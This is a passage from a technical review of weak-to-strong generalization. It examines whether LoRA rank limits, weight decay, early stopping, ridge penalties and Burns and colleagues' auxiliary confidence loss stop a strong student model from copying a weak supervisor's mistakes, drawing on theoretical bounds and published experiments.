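Other experiments with weak supervisors, including EleutherAI's, use LoRA but don't test whether it limits what the student learns from the supervisor's errors. For example, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used it to train Llama and Mistral models on labels from smaller or older models. Without a fully finetuned student for comparison, such experiments can't show what effect LoRA has. A better test would be to train the same student on the same weak labels, with LoRA at several ranks and with full finetuning, then count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each version repeats.

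### A theory of resistance to noise

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) bases its case for low rank on a bound on memorisation, a formula for the best rank, and an argument that students learn correct patterns before wrong labels.

The memorisation bound concerns a rank-r correction BA to a single d × k matrix. The correction has r(d + k) adjustable numbers, but r² of these are redundant, because multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. That leaves r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. According to the theorem, if there are more training examples than this, there is at least one way of labelling them that the correction can't fit.

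The theorem puts no condition on the labels, so it covers systematic errors as well as random ones. But it only shows that there is some labelling the student can't fit, which may not be the supervisor's. The "not bad" supervisor's labels, for example, are easy to fit however many reviews it labels. Even if a student can't fit all its labels, the ones it fails to fit may not be the wrong ones. Steele also notes that a classifier only has to choose the labelled class, not match an exact number, so it may fit more labels than the bound suggests.

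The formula for the best rank comes from adding up three sources of error. Leaving out constant factors, they are

error ≈ r^(−2p) + rd/n + ηrd/n

The first term is the approximation floor, which falls as the rank rises, and p describes how quickly. The second is the error from having only n examples. The third is the harm from wrong labels, which make up a share η of the data. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

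best rank ∝ (n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2p + 1))

The best rank therefore falls as noise increases, but only slightly. Steele suggests that p is usually between 1 and 2. With p = 1, raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 40% multiplies the best rank by (1/1.4)^(1/3), or about 0.89, so a best rank of 8 would fall to about 7. Even if nearly every label were wrong, it would fall only to about 6.

The formula also assumes that wrong labels average out, since their term shrinks as n grows, but systematic errors don't. If the student can already copy a systematic mistake at rank 1, the mistake adds roughly the same amount to the student's total error at every rank, so it doesn't affect which rank is best. Lowering the rank would then reduce the student's ability without removing the mistake.

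Steele tried ranks from 2 to 64 on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, with 30% of the labels flipped. A rank of about 8 worked best. The formula has unknown constants, so it can't predict 8, and this result doesn't confirm it. Testing whether the best rank falls as noise rises would also require sweeps at several noise rates.

The argument about timing makes a stronger assumption, that the supervisor's errors are random. Near the start of training, correctly labelled examples push the student in a few shared directions, while randomly mislabelled ones push it in many unrelated directions. The shared directions are stronger, so the student learns them first. But mislabelled "not bad" reviews all push the student in the same direction, so it could learn that mistake as early as a correct pattern.

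There is also a problem with the formula for when memorisation begins:

t* ∝ log(1/η) / (γσᵣ)

Here γ is the learning rate and σᵣ is the strength of the weakest correct pattern that a rank-r student can learn. A higher-rank student can learn weaker patterns, which lowers σᵣ and makes t* later. As written, the formula therefore implies that higher-rank students memorise wrong labels later, but Steele reports that they did so sooner and calls this consistent with the theorem.

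The experiments all use randomly flipped labels, with DistilBERT (a small language model) for text and a small network for images. After 50 epochs on AG News, students with ranks 2 and 4 still couldn't fit all the labels at the higher noise rates, while students with ranks 32 and 64 came close even with 40% of the labels flipped. Low rank can therefore prevent a small model from memorising random mistakes.

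Steele uses this difference to find wrong labels. The method, called RACT, trains a rank-4 adapter and a rank-16 adapter, then flags any label that the rank-16 adapter fits much better. With 30% of the AG News labels flipped, RACT found 91% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On CIFAR-10 it found only about 60%. Training with RACT gave slightly lower final accuracy than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. RACT would also miss a systematic error that both adapters could fit.

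None of these experiments compares LoRA with full finetuning. Steele cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that LoRA resists noise better, but that paper's main experiments are on programming and mathematics and don't test wrong labels.

### Four million parameters for ten thousand labels

The memorisation bound rarely applies to a large student. Suppose a model has 64 adapted matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and trains on 10,000 weak labels. At rank 8, it has

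64 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 4,194,304

trainable parameters, or about 420 for each label. The theorem covers only one matrix, but a single rank-8 correction already has 65,472 degrees of freedom, more than six times the number of labels. Even at rank 1, the 64 matrices have about 52 parameters per label between them. The bound would apply only if training adapted a single matrix at rank 1, which has 8,191 degrees of freedom.

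Counting information leads to a similar conclusion. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites an estimate that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-8 adapters could hold about 8.4 million bits, while ten thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000. If a fifth of the labels were flipped at random, recording which ones would take about 7,200 bits. A systematic error would take far fewer, because one rule covers every case.

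However, a student with enough parameters to memorise the labels won't necessarily do so. The two-bit estimate describes very long training on artificial data, and a student that sees each label once or twice may store much less. What it can fit also depends on its features and on how training proceeds.

*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) measured the adapter rank a student needs to fit noisy labels, using 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with a fifth of the labels flipped at random. The student was DeiT-Tiny, a small image model, with adapters in its last six blocks. Training only its head didn't fit the labels, even though the head has 19,300 parameters, almost four per image. To fit 99% of the labels within 40 epochs, the student needed a rank between 16 and 24. At rank 24, the adapters have 110,592 parameters, or about 22 per image. But Swin-Tiny, another image model,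 could fit the noisy labels at rank 1, so parameter count was a poor guide to when a student would start memorising.

A student can copy a systematic error without memorising individual labels, so a rank low enough to prevent memorisation might not prevent the student from learning the error. The closest evidence on rank 1 comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a reward for each answer instead of from labels. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and found that rank-1 adapters, with about 3 million parameters in total, did as well as full finetuning. The experiment had no weak supervisor, but it shows that rank-1 corrections can consistently change a large model's behaviour. A simple, consistent mistake would presumably be no harder to learn.

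### Comparisons on wrong labels

LoRA seems to reduce memorisation in practice. Wang and Li (2025) found in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* that language models memorised significantly less of their training text with LoRA than with full finetuning, while still doing well on the task.

The most useful comparison for wrong labels is in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* by Kim, Kim and Lee (2024). They trained BERT, an older language model, to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Some wrong labels were random, and others depended on the text. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the best point in training and averaged over the last few epochs.

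| Wrong labels | Full finetuning, best | LoRA, best | Full finetuning, last epochs | LoRA, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | 50.6% | 50.2% | 42.9% | 47.5% |
| 40%, dependent on the text | 49.0% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| 60%, random | 47.9% | 48.2% | 35.5% | 46.1% |
| 60%, dependent on the text | 44.8% | 44.2% | 38.9% | 39.8% |

LoRA's advantage appears almost entirely in the last epochs. When each method is stopped at its best, the two are never more than 0.6 points apart, so LoRA mainly protects a student that trains for too long. That's still useful, because finding the best time to stop requires correct labels. But the protection depends on the kind of error. With 60% of labels wrong, LoRA's late advantage is 10.6 points for random errors and only 0.9 for errors that depend on the text.

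The limit also hindered learning from the correct labels. When the data contained wrong labels, LoRA students fitted the correctly labelled examples much less closely than when trained on clean data. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a method that tends to bypass the adapters on examples with a high training loss, which are more likely to be mislabelled. In the hardest case in the table, this raised LoRA's late accuracy from 39.8% to 44.8%. The method depends on wrong labels being harder to fit early in training, so it might not work on mistakes that the student learns quickly.

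Ma compared training adapters of many ranks with training the same matrices directly, again with a fifth of the labels flipped. The table gives two small image models' loss on correctly labelled test images (lower is better).

| Training method | DeiT-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| LoRA, worst rank tested (64 for DeiT-Tiny, 96 for ViT-Tiny) | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| LoRA, full rank (192) | 2.07 | 1.87 |
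| Training the matrices directly | 1.98 | 1.80 |

Rank 1 was clearly best, but a moderately high rank was worse than no rank limit. At full rank, LoRA can make any change that direct training can, yet it had a higher loss. The difference must therefore come from how training searches among the possible changes. Ma got a similar curve with human labelling mistakes, so the result isn't confined to artificially flipped labels.

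Rank 1 also beat direct training on Swin-Tiny, but not on DeiT-Small, a larger relative of DeiT-Tiny. In the result most relevant to language models, on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,000 AG News examples, LoRA had a higher loss than direct training at all twelve ranks tested, though only by 0.06 at rank 1. None of these comparisons involved full finetuning, because direct training changed only some of the attention matrices in the last six blocks.

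Much of the benefit of a low rank on DeiT-Tiny could also come from stopping earlier. When Ma used correct labels to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point for each rank, the difference between the best and worst ranks fell from 0.53 to 0.16. Every model chosen this way had stopped training before it fitted the wrong labels.

Steele's *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies labels that people disagree on. A hundred people had judged how the two sentences in each pair were related in meaning, and the students trained on the majority's answer. The loss on the most contested pairs rose during LoRA training in all six language models tested. It fell during full finetuning in the four models that Steele also trained that way.

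This could mean that LoRA keeps a student from learning doubtful labels, or that it keeps the student from learning correct answers to hard questions, since the majority's answer to a contested question may still be the best one available. The LoRA students also learned less from uncontested pairs. In RoBERTa, for example, the loss on these pairs fell by 0.59 with rank-4 LoRA and by 1.05 with full finetuning. Part of this difference may come from poor tuning, because both methods used the same learning rate and LoRA usually works best with one about ten times higher than full finetuning does.

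### Comparisons on correct labels

Comparisons on correct labels show how much ability a model loses when the adapter's rank is limited. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. After four epochs, the model solved 36% of test problems at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256. Full finetuning also reached 50%, after eight epochs. When they trained on 20 billion tokens of code instead, the model solved 22% at rank 256 and 26% with full finetuning.

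"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also measured the weight changes made by full finetuning, which has no rank limit. In training on code, capturing 90% of the variation in these changes took ranks 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA users typically choose. So low rank rules out the solutions that full finetuning normally finds, though low-rank solutions may exist that work just as well.

LoRA trails full finetuning by less on ordinary classification, which is closer to most experiments with weak labels. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that ran each method 10 to 20 times under the same procedure. LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Differences this small are hard to detect. In simulations cited by the same review, comparing single runs missed about three in four real improvements.

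Thinking Machines found that LoRA performed as well as full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapters covered all the layers and had enough capacity for the data. High-rank LoRA and full finetuning had nearly the same loss throughout training, while lower ranks fell behind once they ran out of capacity. Training lasted a single epoch, so the loss measured how well the model predicted examples it hadn't seen. If those examples had come from a weak supervisor, the high-rank LoRA model would have predicted the supervisor about as well as the fully finetuned one, probably including its mistakes. Adapters that match full finetuning may therefore save memory without keeping the supervisor's errors out.

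LoRA could still help by preserving what the student already knows. After training their models on programming questions, Biderman and colleagues tested them on common sense and school science. The fully finetuned model averaged 41% and the rank-64 LoRA model 51%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, although it can forget more at high learning rates. LoRA might therefore protect a skill that the supervisor lacks and that training on its labels would otherwise erode. But these tests measured abilities outside the training task, whereas a student with a weak supervisor has to keep its better judgement within the task, on the questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

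## When should weight decay help, according to theory?

A student with weight decay can still represent any function it could represent without it, unlike a frozen or low-rank student. Weight decay only penalizes large weights, so its effect on a supervisor's error depends on how large the student's weights must be to copy that error. The theory is most exact for a linear head with a ridge penalty.

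Suppose the weak labels contain a part c × x, where x is a feature with variance s that is uncorrelated with the student's other features. With unlimited labels, the student picks the coefficient b that minimises

s(c − b)² + λb²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = c × s/(s + λ)

The penalty therefore shrinks every coefficient, but most of all those on low-variance features. At λ = 0.25, the student keeps 94% of a coefficient on a feature with a variance of 4, but only 50% of one on a feature with a variance of 0.25. A low-variance feature needs a large coefficient to change the predictions much, and the penalty increases with the size of the coefficient.

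### Where the error lies

Suppose a student has one feature of each kind. The correct answer is the high-variance feature with a coefficient of 1, and the supervisor mistakenly adds the low-variance feature, also with a coefficient of 1. The supervisor's error is 1² × 0.25 = 0.25. At λ = 0.25, the student loses about 6% of the correct coefficient, which adds 0.014 to its error, and keeps half of the mistaken one, which adds 0.0625. Its total error is about 0.076, less than a third of the supervisor's. At λ = 4, the student drops nearly all of the mistaken coefficient but also half of the correct one, and its error rises to about 1.0.

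If the features swap roles, the correct answer is the low-variance feature with a coefficient of 1, and the supervisor mistakenly adds 0.25 times the high-variance one. The supervisor's error is again 0.25, because 0.25² × 4 = 0.25. At λ = 0.25, the student loses half of the correct coefficient and keeps 94% of the mistake, so its error is about 0.284, higher than the supervisor's.

| Penalty λ | Student's error when the truth is on the high-variance feature | Student's error when the truth is on the low-variance feature |
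|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.284 |

In the middle column, any penalty below about 1.3 is better than none. In the right-hand column, the best penalty only lowers the error to 0.249.

There is a simple test for whether a very weak penalty helps. Write wᵢ for the supervisor's coefficient on feature i and tᵢ for the correct one. Raising λ slightly above zero lowers the student's error if

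Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − tᵢ) > 0

The sum is 1 in the first arrangement and 0.0625 in the second, where the benefit is barely noticeable. The sum is positive when the supervisor's coefficients are too large on the whole. If the supervisor uses the right feature but gives it a coefficient of 0.5 when the correct value is 1, the sum is −0.25, and shrinking the student's coefficient further can only do harm.

### Supervisors that needed a stronger penalty

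In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani analysed a case where the penalty can't favour one feature over another, because all the features have the same variance. Supervisor and student are both linear models with ridge penalties. The supervisor trains on correct answers with random noise added, and the student trains on the supervisor's predictions for fresh inputs. The supervisor's best penalty is known:

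best penalty = noise variance × (number of features / number of the supervisor's labels)

They prove that a supervisor with this penalty or a stronger one does at least as well as its student, whatever penalty the student uses. The student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor was under-regularised, meaning that its penalty was too weak.

When the supervisor's penalty is exactly right, the student can't improve on the supervisor's coefficients. The theorem treats the true coefficients as random draws from a bell curve, so ridge regression with the best penalty gives the average of all possible true coefficients, weighted by how well each set fits the supervisor's data. Getting closer to the truth than that average would require new information about the task, and the student has none, because its inputs are random and its labels all come from the supervisor. If the supervisor's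 penalty was too strong, its coefficients are already too small, and the student's penalty shrinks them further.

When the supervisor was under-regularised, the outcome depends on how many weak labels the student has. With more labels than features, some range of penalties starting just above zero always helps. One of the paper's simulations has 500 features, 2,000 labels for each model and noise with the same variance as the correct answers, so the supervisor's best penalty is 0.25. According to the paper's formula, a supervisor with no penalty has a squared error of 0.33 (leaving out the noise in the test labels). The student does better than this with any positive penalty below 0.75, and its lowest error is 0.26. With its best penalty, the supervisor would have had an error of 0.24, so the student removes most of the extra error caused by under-regularisation but does not outperform a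 well-regularised supervisor.

A student with fewer labels than features is over-parameterised. It can't recover all of the supervisor's coefficients, and the penalty has to make up for the lost information. For the student to beat its supervisor, the supervisor must be under-regularised by more than a certain amount, and the student's penalty generally has to fall within a band. In another simulated setting, the student has 416 labels for 500 features, and the supervisor's best penalty is 1. With a penalty of 0.2 instead, the supervisor has an error of 0.81 by the same formula. The student's error is 0.84 with almost no penalty and 0.72 with a penalty of 0.2, and it beats its supervisor at any penalty between about 0.01 and 4. If the supervisor's penalty were above about 0.33, the student couldn't beat it with any penalty.

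This result is rather discouraging for ridge penalties on their own, because they bring no improvement when the supervisor has been trained carefully. But it assumes that the student has no information about the task that the supervisor lacks, and people usually want a strong student because it has more.

### A penalty with a better shape

Moniri and Hassani add such knowledge by giving the student a weighted ridge penalty, which penalizes coefficients more in some directions than in others. Their penalty favours one direction, in which even large coefficients are barely penalized. Let ζ be the correlation between this direction and the correct one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Compared with an ordinary ridge penalty of the same strength, the weighted penalty reduces the student's error by ζ² times a nonnegative quantity.

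A student of this kind can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. In the setting with 2,000 labels for each model, that supervisor's error is 0.24. The formula gives the student a best error of about 0.22 when ζ is 0.68 and about 0.09 when ζ is 0.98. When ζ is 0, the favoured direction is useless and the student can't beat the supervisor. Simulations closely matched the formula.

Pretraining can supply a favoured direction without a researcher having to design one. Training a head with ordinary weight decay on features that already emphasise the right direction is mathematically the same as using the weighted penalty on the raw inputs. The first arrangement in the table is an example, because the truth lies on the feature that the student represents most strongly. Ordinary weight decay can therefore stop the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes if pretraining has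 made the correct answer more prominent than those mistakes.

That condition is hard to check without correct labels, and it fails for some of the errors that matter most. If the student strongly represents what its supervisor would say, that representation has high variance, and a ridge penalty will shrink it less than it shrinks a weaker representation of the truth.

### Stopping early

Early stopping has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. If a linear student starts from zero and learns by very small steps, then after training for a time τ it has learned a fraction

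1 − e^(−sτ)

of the supervisor's coefficient on a feature of variance s. High-variance features come first, and with enough time the student learns everything, mistakes included.

Early stopping separates the two kinds of feature more sharply than ridge. At τ = 1, the student from the earlier example has learned 98% of the coefficient on the high-variance feature and 22% of the coefficient on the low-variance feature. Its error is about 0.014 when the truth is on the high-variance feature, compared with 0.069 for the best ridge penalty. But when the truth is on the low-variance feature, its error is 0.39, higher than with any ridge penalty, because the sharper filter then keeps the wrong feature.

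This filter produced the gains that Medvedev and colleagues found in random-feature networks, and those gains disappeared when the student trained to convergence. In their theory, the correct answer lies entirely in directions that the student learns quickly, as in the favourable arrangement here.

They also proved how large the gain can be. Let L be the supervisor's error, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the student's error is at most about L^1.49, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This exponent relies on approximating the network's features as Gaussian. For linear networks with a few strong input directions and many weak ones, they proved a bound of about L² without that approximation. If L is 0.01, L^1.49 is about 0.001 and L² is 0.0001.

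The square is also as far as the improvement can go, because of the lower bound of ¾L² described earlier. Adding more students doesn't escape it. If each student in a chain trains on the previous one's answers, the error of every student is still at least

(1 − √(1 − L))²

which is never below ¼L². With a supervisor at 0.5, no chain of students of this kind can get below about 0.086, however long it is. Like the earlier bound, this one covers only students that start from zero.

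In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette show that the student's error can also fall to the order of the supervisor's error squared in ReLU networks, again under a Gaussian approximation. They describe the correct answer by its degree, which measures complexity much like the degree of a polynomial. A network with d inputs needs more than roughly d² units to learn a degree-two answer. If the supervisor has d³ units, its error is of order 1/d. The student's error falls to order 1/d² if training stops after the student has learned the degree-two part but before it starts fitting the more complex directions that contain the supervisor's errors.

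The stopping time can be harder to choose when the correct answer mixes several degrees. Suppose the correct answer is mostly of degree two with a very small part of degree four, and the supervisor has d⁵ units, enough to learn both. By the time the student has learned the degree-four part, it has also started copying the supervisor's degree-four errors. The supervisor's error is of order 1/d³, and the student's best error is of order 1/d⁵, which is larger than the square of the supervisor's error, of order 1/d⁶.

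With only d³ units, the supervisor can't learn the degree-four part of the answer. If that part's share of the answer is proportional to 1/d, the supervisor's error is of order 1/d. The student's error is of the same order even at its best stopping time, so the student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor. Stopping early filters out what the supervisor added by accident, but the student still can't learn the missing degree-four part from the supervisor's labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes the same filtering in linear regression, where the student gains by training for fewer steps than its supervisor.

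### How fast the error falls with more data

The results so far concern whether a penalty helps at a given amount of data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study whether it can improve the scaling law, which describes how quickly error falls as the supervisor gets more correct labels. Unlike a constant-factor gain, the benefit of a better scaling law keeps growing with the amount of data. The supervisor and the student are both random-feature networks with a ridge penalty on the trained layer.

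Their answer depends on why the supervisor makes errors:

- If the supervisor's size and penalty are the best possible, no student can improve the scaling law.
- If most of its error comes from noise in its training labels, a student with a suitable size and penalty always can.
- If most of its error comes from having too few units or too strong a penalty, a student sometimes can, but only if it has more units than the supervisor and the correct answer is smooth enough.

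One case from their theory shows how the noisy supervisor's student outperforms it. In this case, the kth feature direction has variance 1/k², and the correct answer's squared coefficient on it is 1/k³. Both networks are extremely wide and have n labels. Their loss sums the errors over all n examples and adds λ times the squared weights. A supervisor with λ fixed at 1 effectively learns about n^(1/2) directions. Label noise adds error of order 1/n for each direction it learns, so its total error is of order n^(−1/2). With a million labels, it learns about 1,000 directions and has an error of order 1/1,000.

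If the student's penalty grows as n^(1/3), the student learns only about n^(1/3) directions, or 100 with a million labels. It avoids most of the noise that the supervisor learned in the other directions, which contain very little of the correct answer. The student's error is then of order n^(−2/3), or about 1/10,000 with a million labels, which is the best rate either model can achieve. The supervisor could have reached the same rate by using the stronger penalty.

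The student can achieve the best rate even when the supervisor's penalty is so weak that the supervisor's own error doesn't fall with more data. In every case where the scaling law improves, though, the student has to be limited to learning fewer directions than its supervisor did, even in the third case on the list, where the student has more units.

Simulations with 20,000 input dimensions matched these predictions. Wu and colleagues' error formula also fitted the results of random-feature students well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for several penalties and dataset sizes. But every supervisor here is a model whose errors come from noise, a poorly chosen penalty or too few units, so we can infer little from the theory about a supervisor with a consistent false belief. More data wouldn't shrink such an error, and if it lay along one of the student's strongest directions, a stronger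 penalty would remove correct information in weaker directions before it removed the error.

### Students that fit every weak label

Some students beat the supervisor without a penalty or early stopping, even though they fit all of their weak labels exactly. Often something else has the same effect as the penalty, so these cases don't necessarily contradict the idea that copying has to be prevented.

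Go back to the student with two useful features, and give it a million extra features of pure noise, each with a variance of 0.00025. It now has far more features than labels, so many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and it takes the one with the smallest total squared size. Gradient descent from zero does the same. On the useful features, this student behaves almost exactly like one with a ridge penalty of

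λ ≈ (total variance of the noise features) / (number of labels)

With 1,000 labels, that is 250/1,000 = 0.25, so the student's error is about 0.076 in the favourable arrangement, even though the student fits every training label. This is the benign overfitting described earlier, in which the noise features fit what the penalty would have left unfitted.

The hidden penalty weakens as the number of labels grows. With 10,000 labels it is only 0.025, and the student's error rises to 0.21, close to the supervisor's 0.25.

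In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai prove an extreme version for classification. Their supervisor trains on so few correct labels that it does barely better than chance. The student can represent the supervisor exactly, and it fits every weak label. Yet as the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels but not too many. With too few, it does no better than chance.

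This can happen because a very small part of the supervisor's rule points in the right direction, and the rest is spread thinly over a huge number of other features. The student's pretrained features emphasise the right direction, so that small part adds up across the weak labels, while the rest does not.

The theorem requires demanding assumptions. The features are Gaussian, and the correct answer depends on a single direction that is among the most prominent in the student's features. The student must also have very many features. If the supervisor has n correct labels, one combination that satisfies the theorem is about n^1.1 weak labels and n² features for the student. For 1,000 correct labels, that would be about 2,000 weak labels and a million features. The guarantee is exact only in the limit.

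Wu and Sahai also expect imitation to return when weak labels greatly outnumber the features, or when the supervisor's mistaken direction is moderately prominent among the student's features. Human errors could easily meet the second condition, since a model trained on human writing has probably learned to represent common misconceptions.

Oh and colleagues prove that exact fitting can succeed in a network that learns its own features. Each input resembles an image cut into patches and contains noise along with an easy clue to the correct label, a hard clue, or both. The supervisor is linear and can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on inputs that have only hard ones. But it correctly labels inputs that have both, and the student can learn the hard clues from these.

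When data are scarce, the student also memorises the noise in each input, and this lets it fit the wrong labels. Whether it still does well on new inputs depends on whether

(number of weak labels) × p²h⁴ / (σ⁴d)

is above or below a constant. Here p is the share of inputs with both clues, h is the strength of the hard clue, σ is the strength of the noise and d is the number of dimensions. The expression is about 0.5 in their simulation with 75 weak labels, where the student did no better than its supervisor, and about 13.5 in the one with 2,000, where it did. The theorem needs many inputs with both clues, because without them the supervisor wouldn't label enough hard clues correctly.

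With far more data, the student needs early stopping. In a test on altered MNIST digits, the student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. This fits the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, and there were only five runs of each kind.

Zeinalpour and Najafi reach a similar conclusion for the student that is limited only by its number of labels. Their models have no extra noise features, but keeping the weights small while fitting too few labels still shrinks the low-variance directions most. The effect depends on the variances differing. If they are all equal, a shortage of labels shrinks every direction by the same proportion, and they conclude that the student then needs an explicit ridge penalty to improve. (A very noisy supervisor is an exception. If it does worse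 than always answering zero, shrinking everything equally does help.)

In a large study of language models, adding more labels from a supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. If this happens because the hidden penalty fades, explicit weight decay should matter most when weak labels are plentiful, because its strength relative to the average loss doesn't depend on the number of labels.

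## Have weight decay, dropout and other penalties worked in practice?

In the few published tests on language models, penalties on a student's weights haven't measurably improved what it learns from a weak supervisor. A penalty on the student's predictions has sometimes helped a lot, but it is unreliable and depends on the student already having a good answer of its own.

### Penalties on the weights

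Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout to stop their students from imitating the weak labels, and found no significant improvement. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the student's weights during training as the final model, didn't help either. They also saw no benefit from a loss function designed for wrong labels or from adding random noise to the weak labels. The noise made students match their supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but didn't make them more accurate in the end.

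Weight decay may have had too little time to take effect. In its standard form, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose η is 0.00001 and λ is 0.1, which are ordinary values for finetuning a large model, and the student goes through 10,000 weak labels twice in batches of 32. Over those 625 steps, weight decay shrinks the weights by about 0.06% in total. A penalty ten times stronger would shrink them by about 0.6%. The ridge penalties in theoretical work such as *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* have their full effect because the student trains until its weights settle.

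Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values. To pull them towards those values instead, the penalty would be λ × Σ(θ − θ₀)², where θ is a weight's current value and θ₀ its pretrained one. Published tests of that penalty on a weaker model's labels are hard to find, as are newer tests of weight decay or dropout. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed the loss or the labels instead. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights might not help much anyway, since the student can copy a simple mistake with only a small change to its weights.

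Dropout and weight averaging seem better suited to random errors than to systematic ones. A pattern that many units represent survives dropout. Averaging smooths out fluctuations between training steps, but if every step moves the student towards the same mistake, the average moves there too, slightly later.

### How much the null result shows

The caveat about LoRA applies here too: regularisation could matter more for students that are better at imitating weak labels than these were.

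The caveat doesn't fully explain the result, though, because copying errors made these students less accurate. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point, as judged by correct labels, raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. So there was room to improve PGR, but weight decay and dropout didn't noticeably improve it, which is some evidence against them, at least in the form tested.

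The finding of "no significant improvement" isn't strong evidence that these penalties don't help. Like the LoRA test, these tests were preliminary, and Burns and colleagues report neither the penalty strengths they tried nor the scores. The penalties could have produced a small gain hidden by noise, been too weak to change anything, or removed as much knowledge as error. Burns and colleagues also kept their largest model out of most method development, so these tests probably used smaller students, for which even their most successful penalty did little. A convincing negative result would need to show no benefit across a range of strengths, from one with no visible effect to one that clearly damages the student.

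### How the confidence loss works

That more successful penalty is the auxiliary confidence loss, which acts on the student's answers and leaves its weights free:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(s, w) + α × CE(s, ŝ)

Here s is the probability that the student gives to "yes", w is the weak label, and ŝ is the student's own answer, which is s rounded to 1 or 0. CE(s, q) is the cross-entropy of s against a target q, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the blended label described earlier, (1 − α)w + αŝ.

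Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1. Cross-entropy pushes the student's score (the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability) in proportion to the target minus the prediction.

| α | Blended label | Push on the student's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain finetuning) | 0.2 | −0.5, towards "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1, weakly towards "no" |
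| 0.75 | 0.8 | +0.1, towards "yes" |

Plain finetuning would move the student to 0.2 and reverse its answer. At α = 0.5, the student would settle at 0.6, less sure but still answering "yes". At α = 0.75, training on a "no" label would make it more confident in "yes".

On a single example, then, the loss gives a student almost no incentive to change its answer once α is 0.5 or above. The student still has to learn the task, so Burns and colleagues start α at zero and raise it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student's "own answer" therefore comes partly from the weak labels it has just learned from. The loss preserves what the student learns early, which is correct only if the student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's errors.

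A student could also satisfy the second term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, the rounding threshold is adjusted, rather than fixed at 0.5, so that exactly half the answers in each batch round to "yes". This suits the datasets because they contain equal numbers of both answers. The adjustment usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. It requires knowing roughly how common each answer should be, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

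### Large gains for the largest students

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets, the student performed almost as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

The improvement seems to come from less copying. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of cases, a student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor. The loss also made the stopping time less important. For large gaps between student and supervisor, choosing that time with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 0.15 with plain finetuning, but only by about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

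Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it, and it helped little or did harm when student and supervisor were close in size. It also did badly on datasets where larger models scored worse even when trained on correct labels, and it recovered very little when the prompt stated the supervisor's answer.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which rewarded the student just for keeping its probabilities away from 0.5, with no reference to its rounded answer. This helped linear heads in early tests, but in full finetuning it generally did worse than the main loss, and it gave negative results on heavily imbalanced data.

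### Weaker results elsewhere

EleutherAI repeated the test with its half-billion-parameter supervisor and eight-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. A t-test on the average gain gave p = 0.135, so if the loss made no difference on average, a result at least this favourable would occur about 13.5% of the time. A Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their exact sizes, gave p = 0.079.

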